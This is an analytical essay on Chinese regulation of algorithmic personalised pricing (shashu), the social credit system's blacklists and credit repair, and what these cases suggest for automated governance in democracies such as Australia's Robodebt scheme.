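Wen and Zhu see Article 24 as the central rule against shashu and prefer it to older consumer law, because controls on personal data can stop a personalised price before anyone pays it. Article 16 supports this by barring platforms from refusing service to people who withhold consent, unless the data is needed to provide that service. Companies must also assess the effects of automated decisions in advance and keep the report for at least three years. In serious cases, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover.

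The law also makes it easier to sue. If a person shows that a company infringed their rights and caused them harm, the company must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Prosecutors and consumer organisations may sue on behalf of large groups. But Lin would still have to show that the platform had treated her differently, and she cannot see whether it did. It is also doubtful whether 70 yuan on a hotel room is a "major" enough effect to give her the right to an explanation.

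### The rules of 2026

News reports give different dates for the newest rules partly because regulators issued two sets within weeks of each other. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the market regulator and the internet regulator published a draft of the pricing rules on 23 August 2025 and took comments until 22 September. The final text is dated 9 December 2025, but the agencies released it on 20 December, as Fan and Ouyang (2025) reported the next day in *New rules aim for platforms' healthy growth*. The rules took effect on 10 April 2026 for five years.

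The market and internet regulators also issued the Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Online Trading Platform Rules, which govern the terms platforms set for shoppers and merchants. The measures are dated 18 December 2025. The regulators announced them on 7 January 2026, the date Sixth Tone gives, and they took effect on 1 February.

Article 15 of the pricing rules targets shashu. As quoted in PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*, it bars platforms and the merchants on them from using data, algorithms or platform rules to set different prices for the same goods under the same transaction conditions, without the consumer's knowledge, based on information such as willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits. Article 31 of the January measures similarly bars platforms from using their own rules to charge different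 prices without consumers' knowledge.

Both articles therefore prohibit hidden differences. Article 8 of the pricing rules allows different prices for people whose transaction conditions differ if the platform displays the rules prominently, and platforms that use dynamic pricing must explain what affects the price. The 2021 law still forbids unreasonable differences, even when they are disclosed. *Between Transparency and Reasonableness*, from the Peter A Allard School of Law, calls the transparency requirement "formal control" and the test of reasonableness "substantive control".

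Much now depends on what counts as the same transaction conditions. If being a new customer is a different condition, Zhou's 80-yuan coupon is an ordinary promotion once the platform has published its terms; if not, it may be shashu. After the January announcement, the Chinese outlet Tide News published a commentary calling for clearer criteria on this point.

The new rules do more to secure evidence. Platforms must keep price and transaction records, file their algorithms with the authorities and give regulators the information they require. Shoppers who appeal against an action a platform took under its own rules can also insist that a person decide the appeal if only software has handled it. But Article 26 of the pricing rules waives penalties for minor, harmless violations that a company corrects in time, which may well include a price difference of a few yuan on a single order.

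An antitrust case in July 2026 suggests how much regulators can find out when they choose to investigate. The market regulator ordered Trip.com to pay 5.2 billion yuan in fines and confiscated income, according to Slaughter and May's *A costly trip*. Investigators analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data and examined the company's code. They found tools that tracked prices on rival sites and lowered hotels' prices without the hotels' consent. The case concerned Trip.com's treatment of hotels, not shashu, but the same methods could show whether a platform gives its regular customers worse prices.

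### Whether a ban could raise prices

A complete ban on personalised prices can help or harm loyal customers, depending on who else is in the market. Some researchers think it would hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the invented example, a platform limited to one price would choose 500 yuan, so Lin would pay 10 yuan more than before and Zhou would not book. With two customers like Zhou, the platform's best single price would be 430 yuan. Lin would then save 60 yuan, and the other two would each pay 10 yuan more.

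In HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms*, Xiao Lei, Pin Gao and Zongsen Yang warn that banning personalised prices could make tacit collusion easier, with competing firms keeping prices high without agreeing to do so. A firm that can personalise prices can offer a discount only to its rivals' customers. If it must charge everyone the same, it has to give its existing customers the discount too, so undercutting costs more and high prices are easier to sustain. The researchers would therefore restrict price discrimination without banning it, or enforce equal prices at random.

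Their real-world example is British insurance. From 2022 the UK's financial regulator barred insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones for home and motor cover, and premiums soon had their largest monthly rise in over eight years. This is weak evidence of collusion, because the rule may have led insurers to withdraw the cheap offers they had used to attract new customers, or their costs may have risen.

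Lei and colleagues expect a ban to work better in travel booking, because several sites sell the same rooms and compete hard. The Trip.com decision weakens that assumption. The regulator found that the company had held more than half of China's online hotel booking market since 2020, had kept some hotels off rival sites and had stopped others from charging less there.

China's rules do not go as far as the complete ban these researchers oppose, since platforms may still vary prices openly. Article 16 of the pricing rules forbids companies from colluding through algorithms, though this will be difficult to apply where firms have made no agreement. People object to shashu partly because the platform hides it. A shopper who knows that regular customers get smaller coupons can look elsewhere, even if the average price stays the same.

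### Collaborative authoritarianism

Yu uses the history of shashu to argue for her idea of collaborative authoritarianism, in which the public, media and firms help shape policy while the Party stays in charge. She objects to treating algorithm regulation as simply control over society, or as a fight between big technology companies and big government. She says the 2021 law followed more than three years of heated discussion, many online complaints and some legal cases.

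The idea draws on three older ones. Min Jiang, and separately Baogang He and Mark Warren, described a *deliberative* authoritarianism, in which rulers consult the public on some questions without giving up power. In Rebecca MacKinnon's *networked* authoritarianism, people have room to argue and complain online, while the state watches and censors them. In Christopher Heurlin's *responsive* version, the government changes policy after protests. Yu combines these and pays more attention to how the participants, including the platforms, influence one another.

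A simpler explanation is that the leadership had decided to curb large technology firms and found shashu a popular reason for doing so. The timing fits this explanation too. In 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and Meituan 3.44 billion, both for forcing merchants to deal only with them. Yu's public sources can show that complaints came before the law, but not that the law would have been different without them. These sources also come from media and websites that the state censors, so a long public argument about shashu may be a sign that officials were content to allow it.

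Better evidence would come from successive drafts of the law, if they changed after particular complaints, or from records of what officials read and discussed. It would also help to compare shashu with problems that caused as much anger but that the leadership had no wish to tackle. If complaints about those problems brought no action, the state's own priorities would explain the regulation of shashu better than public pressure does.

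Later events give each explanation some support. The news site Huanqiu (环球网) reports that the agencies revised the pricing rules after the public consultation. Xin writes in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* that regulators have repeatedly named price discrimination as a major source of consumer complaints. The Trip.com investigation also began after complaints, but these came from hotels, industry groups and competitors, who are better organised than shoppers. The regulator also had its own aim, which was to stop price wars that it considers destructive.

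Official responses can also be shallow. In The China Quarterly (2025), Jieren Hu, Xuan Gong and Yun Zhao used statistics and interviews to study online petitions, and found that local officials under pressure often handled complaints only for show, to satisfy their superiors. National pricing rules are a more substantial response, but they help shoppers only if someone enforces them.

Complaints about shashu also had an advantage over complaints about officials because they targeted companies the state already wanted to restrain. The 2021 law applies to government bodies too, but Wang found no court case of a citizen suing the government over an automated decision. Collaborative authoritarianism therefore explains how China regulates firms more convincingly than it explains how China limits the state's own use of data.

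## Social credit scoring and what the Chinese case implies for other countries

The Chinese state's best-known use of data about its own citizens is the social credit system, a collection of schemes. The government does not give every citizen a single score, though foreign accounts have often said it does. In a March 2026 article that Larry Catá Backer reposted on a blog, Ariane Ollier-Malaterre and five other scholars call that description erroneous and say some early academic work repeated it. Later research has found that the schemes are fragmented and often dysfunctional, and that they affect businesses more than individuals.

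It is easy to see how the mistake arose. In 2014 the State Council published a plan to make people, firms and government agencies more trustworthy by 2020. A year later Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, launched Sesame Credit, which did give people a number, and a few local governments were already running points schemes. Foreign readers combined these into one system, but different bodies run them:

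| Part | Who runs it | What causes a bad record | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial credit records | The central bank and licensed agencies | Late loan repayments | Difficulty borrowing |
| National blacklists | Courts and regulators | Defying a court judgment, or a serious breach of a regulator's rules | Limits on travel, jobs, licences and public contracts |
| Local pilots | City and county governments | Points lost for breaches such as traffic offences | Mostly missed rewards |
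| Sesame Credit | Ant | A low score under the company's own formula | Fewer perks, such as rentals without a deposit |

There are also red lists, which name people and firms with good records and offer them benefits such as cheaper loans.

### Getting on a list and getting off

The courts' blacklist names people and firms that have not obeyed a judgment, typically an order to pay a debt. The National Development and Reform Commission (国家发展改革委), the planning agency that also helped write the pricing rules, publishes the official list of punishments, *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025). Those on the blacklist may not bid for government contracts, set up a financial company or take a job in the civil service or a state enterprise. In a 2023 article for East Asia Forum, Yu adds travel restrictions, public shaming and sometimes harm to close relatives, all lasting until the debtor complies. Courts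 work with more than ten agencies, including the aviation regulator, to trace debtors and their property. In 2025 they held 4,461 people criminally accountable for defying judgments (Cao, 2026, *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings*), but many more people are on the blacklist.

For firms, the process usually begins with a regulator. Under the market regulator's new rules, in force since 15 July 2026, a firm must receive a fairly severe penalty before its case goes to the credit supervision authority (LexisNexis, *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities with Serious Unlawful*, 2026).

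The national list contains 14 kinds of punishment in three groups. Public bodies may take away rights, such as by limiting someone's spending or travel abroad. They may also withhold favours such as subsidies and awards, or inspect a firm more closely. Banks and other private organisations may decide for themselves to lend more cautiously. Most of the detailed entries restate penalties from other laws. For example, if a restaurant loses its licence under the Food Safety Law, its owner and responsible managers cannot apply for another food licence for a set period. Many countries have similar rules without calling them social credit. The Chinese system also publishes and shares the record, so someone can lose a job because of an unrelated unpaid debt.

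Agencies may not invent blacklists. The companion catalogue, 国家发展改革委's *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）* (2025), also limits them to 13 categories of information, such as court rulings, business registration and contract performance. New editions of both documents replaced the 2025 versions in April 2026 and kept the same totals, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). These limits are weaker than they look because a policy document from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council can authorise a new punishment without a law, as one did for several of the penalties for court debtors. The government published a draft national law in November 2022, but China had not enacted it by mid-January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

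A person or firm can also apply to have a bad record removed, a process officials call credit repair. The State Council's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) reports that the Credit China website accepts all such applications under a June 2025 plan. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* describes new credit repair rules for companies, in force since 1 April 2026. The central bank's loan records, by contrast, show a late payment for five years after the borrower has repaid the debt. In December 2025 the bank announced a one-time exception for people whose finances had suffered during the pandemic or for other reasons. According to People's Daily, it would hide overdue sums of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026, with no application needed.

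### From the Panopticon to a "method"

Yu's view of social credit changed considerably between 2017 and 2025. In her 2017 editorial, she described the system as "spearheaded by Sesame Credit" and the surveillance it allowed as panoptic, a reference to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. The sentence ends a paragraph on Nicholas Loubere's article about online lending, so it may partly summarise his view, but she did not distance herself from it. In her 2023 article, she contradicts the claim about Sesame Credit by tracing social credit to a bank-credit registry of the 1990s and a local pilot in Suining in 2010, five years before Ant launched Sesame Credit.

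By about 2019 Yu was writing of "gamified obedience", in which rewards nudge people to behave well and the state rarely needs to coerce them. In *Social Credit*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she still said that algorithms scored individuals and businesses, and that a national version would reportedly start in 2020. But she now objected to foreign accounts of total control. She told a story, collected in Beijing that July, about a housing compound whose managers made the main gate entrance-only and enforced the rule with facial recognition cameras. The residents organised on WeChat and made anonymous calls to the local government. A week later the managers switched off the cameras but kept the one-way sign, and everyone went on using the gate as before.

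The story shows that residents could sometimes resist surveillance, though Yu notes that the managers might go back on the deal. It is weak evidence about social credit, because the dispute was about a gate and nobody's score was at stake. In the same article, Yu asks whether people can refuse to comply with the state or a platform, and answers "No." Another paper from that year, *Datafication, dataveillance, and the social credit system as China’s new normal* (2019), treated social credit as part of "data-driven authoritarianism", which is much closer to Yu's own 2017 reading.

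In 2023 Yu proposed understanding social credit "as method". In her interview with Digital Asia Hub, she described it as a changing set of local practices and administrative techniques, some of them for show, and "not a system". She explained that officials try something, see how people react and then adjust it. She used "as method" again in the title of a talk announced in September 2024, *The Social Credit System as Method* (PHBS, 2024).

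The Chinese term *zhengxin* means financial creditworthiness, which covers loan records and, in Yu's account, the debtors' blacklist. *Xinyong* means a broader social trustworthiness, and local pilots experimented mainly with this. Officials took points from people who refused to give up a reserved seat on public transport or who neglected elderly parents. In Hangzhou, people could lose points for not sorting their rubbish. Taking part was voluntary, although schools, hospitals and government offices pressed their staff to join. Many residents knew little about the schemes. Beijing later told local governments to soften harsh punishments for minor misconduct.

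The idea of a method fits these pilots well. Yu and Creemers note that early attempts to bring social credit into everyday life failed, often because of public protest. The idea is less helpful for the national blacklists, which have fixed grounds and penalties. Since 2023, the central government has been trying to make the rest of the system more uniform. According to China's State Council, a March 2025 guideline set out 23 measures for a system with "unified rules". Its full text, *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), extends credit records to government bodies that break their promises to investors and contractors.

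Local governments are still making social credit rules, but these may be moving away from private morals. The city of Chaoyang in Liaoning province won approval in July 2026 for its own regulation, *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026). It defines social credit as acting in good faith and meeting legal and contractual duties, which leaves little obvious room for deducting points over matters such as a seat on a bus.

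The national list of punishments covers far more than the financial sector, where Yu and Creemers placed most social credit in 2025. It applies to food producers, film companies, teachers, ships' captains and doctors who break the rules on organ transplants.

### Household registration as an early kind of scoring

Yu and Creemers also trace social credit to China's long history of registering its people. Imperial governments recorded households and their property to collect taxes, allocate land and find labourers and soldiers. The People's Republic has its own household registration, *hukou*, which classifies people as urban or rural. Under Mao it controlled where people could live and what resources they received, and Yu and Creemers compare it to a caste system. Later governments relaxed the limits on movement, and millions of villagers went to work in the cities. Shenzhen then added a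 points system that allocated rights and public goods by numerical assessment, to attract the people it considered most valuable.

Shenzhen's points system is the most convincing link between household registration and scoring. A rural hukou is a category, usually inherited, that nobody can raise by behaving better, whereas a points system ranks people individually and lets them improve their position, though this may be much easier for those with more education or money. Chinese officials were used to sorting people long before they had computers, but that does not establish that social credit grew out of hukou. Yu traces it more immediately to the debt defaults and market fraud of the 1990s.

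### Starting from China

In their edited volume *Automating Governance in China?*, published in June 2025, Yu and Creemers want researchers to begin with what Chinese officials, firms and citizens do with a technology, instead of measuring China against Western expectations. They doubt there is a single "Chinese" approach to automated decisions, so they prefer to study particular systems closely and then ask what each suggests about China and about the technology elsewhere.

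They argue in part against studies that explain everything by regime type, meaning China's authoritarianism. They accept that the Party wants to stay in power, but point out that most governing parties do, and that this goal does not explain why officials choose one system over another. Such studies also tend to treat the state and society as opponents and pay too little attention to disagreements inside the Party, which has more members than Germany has citizens. Local governments try out policies before Beijing extends them, and they decide much of what a central order means in practice.

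The central government hopes that automation will leave local officials less discretion and so fewer chances for corruption. But Yu and Creemers describe how neighbourhood staff can spend so much time entering data that they have little left for work on the streets. Some invent records to meet their targets, and others send manipulated information upwards to deceive their superiors. A database meant to show Beijing what local officials are doing then contains whatever those officials choose to enter. The Henan health code scandal is another example of how the system can fail. Yu and Creemers call the officials punished for it scapegoats of a discriminatory system that the state had designed and promoted, though "scapegoats" may be too generous to the two officials who took the decision.

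The legal scholars Cheung and Chen give a darker account in *From Datafication to Data State*. They define a "data state" as one that can use data to monitor, evaluate and control people comprehensively, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. Their article covers the years up to 2020 and warns of what could happen if social credit fully integrated its functions and connected to other government data systems. It has not yet done so. In April 2025 an official report on the State Council's new guideline still listed fragmented rules and data silos among the problems to solve. Cheung and Chen also object that the system imposes disproportionate punishments semi-automatically, which already happens without full integration, as when a father's debt affects his child.

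The volume's publisher quotes a passage from Marianne von Blomberg's review in The China Quarterly. Von Blomberg finds that Yu and Creemers succeed in using China as more than a contrast with Western experience, and calls the contributions timely. Publishers choose such passages for their praise, so this one is a poor guide to any reservations in the review.

Yu and Creemers concede that China is not a liberal democracy, that no other government is as ambitious in automating its society, and that their own book follows the usual practice of studying Chinese technology as a tool of authoritarian rule. The last concession softens their criticism of studies that focus on regime type. They still think regime type matters, but they object to treating it as the answer to every question.

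### What carries over to democracies

Democracies also score and sort people. Yu and Creemers borrow the term "citizen scoring" from Lina Dencik and colleagues, who define it as governments' use of data analytics to categorise, assess and predict the behaviour of individuals and populations. They also use David Lyon's idea of social sorting, the use of surveillance data to place people in categories that are then treated differently. Banks and insurers have sorted people this way for decades, and Lyon observed that words such as efficiency and convenience make the sorting seem harmless.

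In her 2023 article, Yu calls the financial side of social credit "broadly comparable" to Western credit rating. The comparison is fair for the central bank's loan records but less so for the debtors' blacklist, which she puts under the same heading, because a poor credit rating in London or Sydney does not keep anyone off a plane. Even this difference is partly one of degree, since the United States can refuse a passport to someone who owes enough tax or child support.

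Australia's Robodebt scheme is closer to the failures that Yu and Creemers describe. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to average welfare recipients' yearly income across fortnights and demanded money back when the averages did not match what they had reported. Many recipients owed nothing but had to find old payslips to prove it. As with people whose health codes turned red by mistake, officials treated the decisions against them as correct until someone showed otherwise.

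Three of the Chinese lessons apply well beyond China:

- Systems often fail locally, where staff have too little time, poor data or targets that reward false entries.
- Senior people who designed or approved a system can leave junior staff to take the blame for it.
- People without the right data or device lose out, as many older people did under the health code. In many countries, someone who has never borrowed money can look like a poor risk to a bank.

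The volume's last chapter, on the "algorithmic divide", discusses this kind of exclusion and proposes an agenda for comparing countries. The chapter is by Peter K. Yu, not Haiqing Yu.

People's options after a failure depend much more on the country. In 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that one Robodebt demand was unlawful, and a royal commission later questioned former ministers in public. This took years, so independent courts do not guarantee quick relief. But Zhengzhou's depositors had no comparable way to make national leaders answer for the health code. Yu and Creemers explain that when Chinese leaders speak of the "rule of law", they mostly mean making officials behave consistently, and do not intend the law to place meaningful limits on the state. They add that digital reforms in the courts have strengthened the Party-state's authority over judges. If a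 foreign government copied China's blacklists but not its courts, the lists would work quite differently.

### Does the comparison understate coercion?

Treating China as one case among many can make it look milder than it is, especially if the examples chosen are mild. Social credit is a fairly gentle example of Chinese state power, much less harsh than the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch has reported that police in Xinjiang used this database to pick out people, many of them Uyghurs, for investigation and detention. Yu and Creemers discuss the platform mainly to illustrate the manual work behind automation. They do not mention Xinjiang in that passage, and so leave out the most important thing about the platform.

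The volume does address repression. Ausma Bernot's chapter examines how the authorities monitor and criminalise LGBTQIA+ activism. She is also one of the six scholars in the article that Backer reposted, where she describes helping to organise a 2016 meeting of transgender activists. The evening before it began, police contacted a volunteer to ask about the event, and the organisers learned for the first time that officers had been watching them. They moved the meeting and switched to encrypted messages. Bernot writes that activists have since faced closer surveillance, passport refusals and prison.

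This pressure also affects what researchers can learn about consent. Fan Liang, another of the six, describes censored survey questions, self-censoring participants and wariness towards foreign researchers. Yu wrote in about 2019 that most people in China found social credit acceptable. That may be true, and many had good reason to want protection from fraud, but people who fear the consequences of complaining will also tell an interviewer that they approve.

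Yu is right that foreign writers exaggerated social credit, and *Governing Digital China* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025) also rejects the "Big Brother" picture of Chinese digital government. Writers can correct that picture without playing down coercion elsewhere, because the same state can run a clumsy points scheme in one city and an efficient system of political policing in another.

### Does the broad definition blur the comparison?

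Yu and Creemers note that some parts of social credit still rely on officials collecting and entering data in traditional ways, with some help from WeChat. Yu's broad definition of automated decision-making includes this work.

But the definition also covers very different systems. In one, a court decides that a debtor has defied a judgment, and computers then pass the debtor's name to other agencies. In the other, Sesame Credit calculates a score from a formula, with no official or judge involved. If both count as automated decisions, a finding that China uses more of them than Australia could mean that its software makes more decisions, or only that its agencies share more lists.

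Comparisons would be clearer if researchers recorded, for each system, who makes the decision, what the software contributes and how a person can object. This record would also help show which remedies suit each system. Someone with an unexpectedly low Sesame Credit score would need an explanation of the software, but that would be of little use to a debtor on the courts' list, who needs a way to challenge the judgment or the listing.
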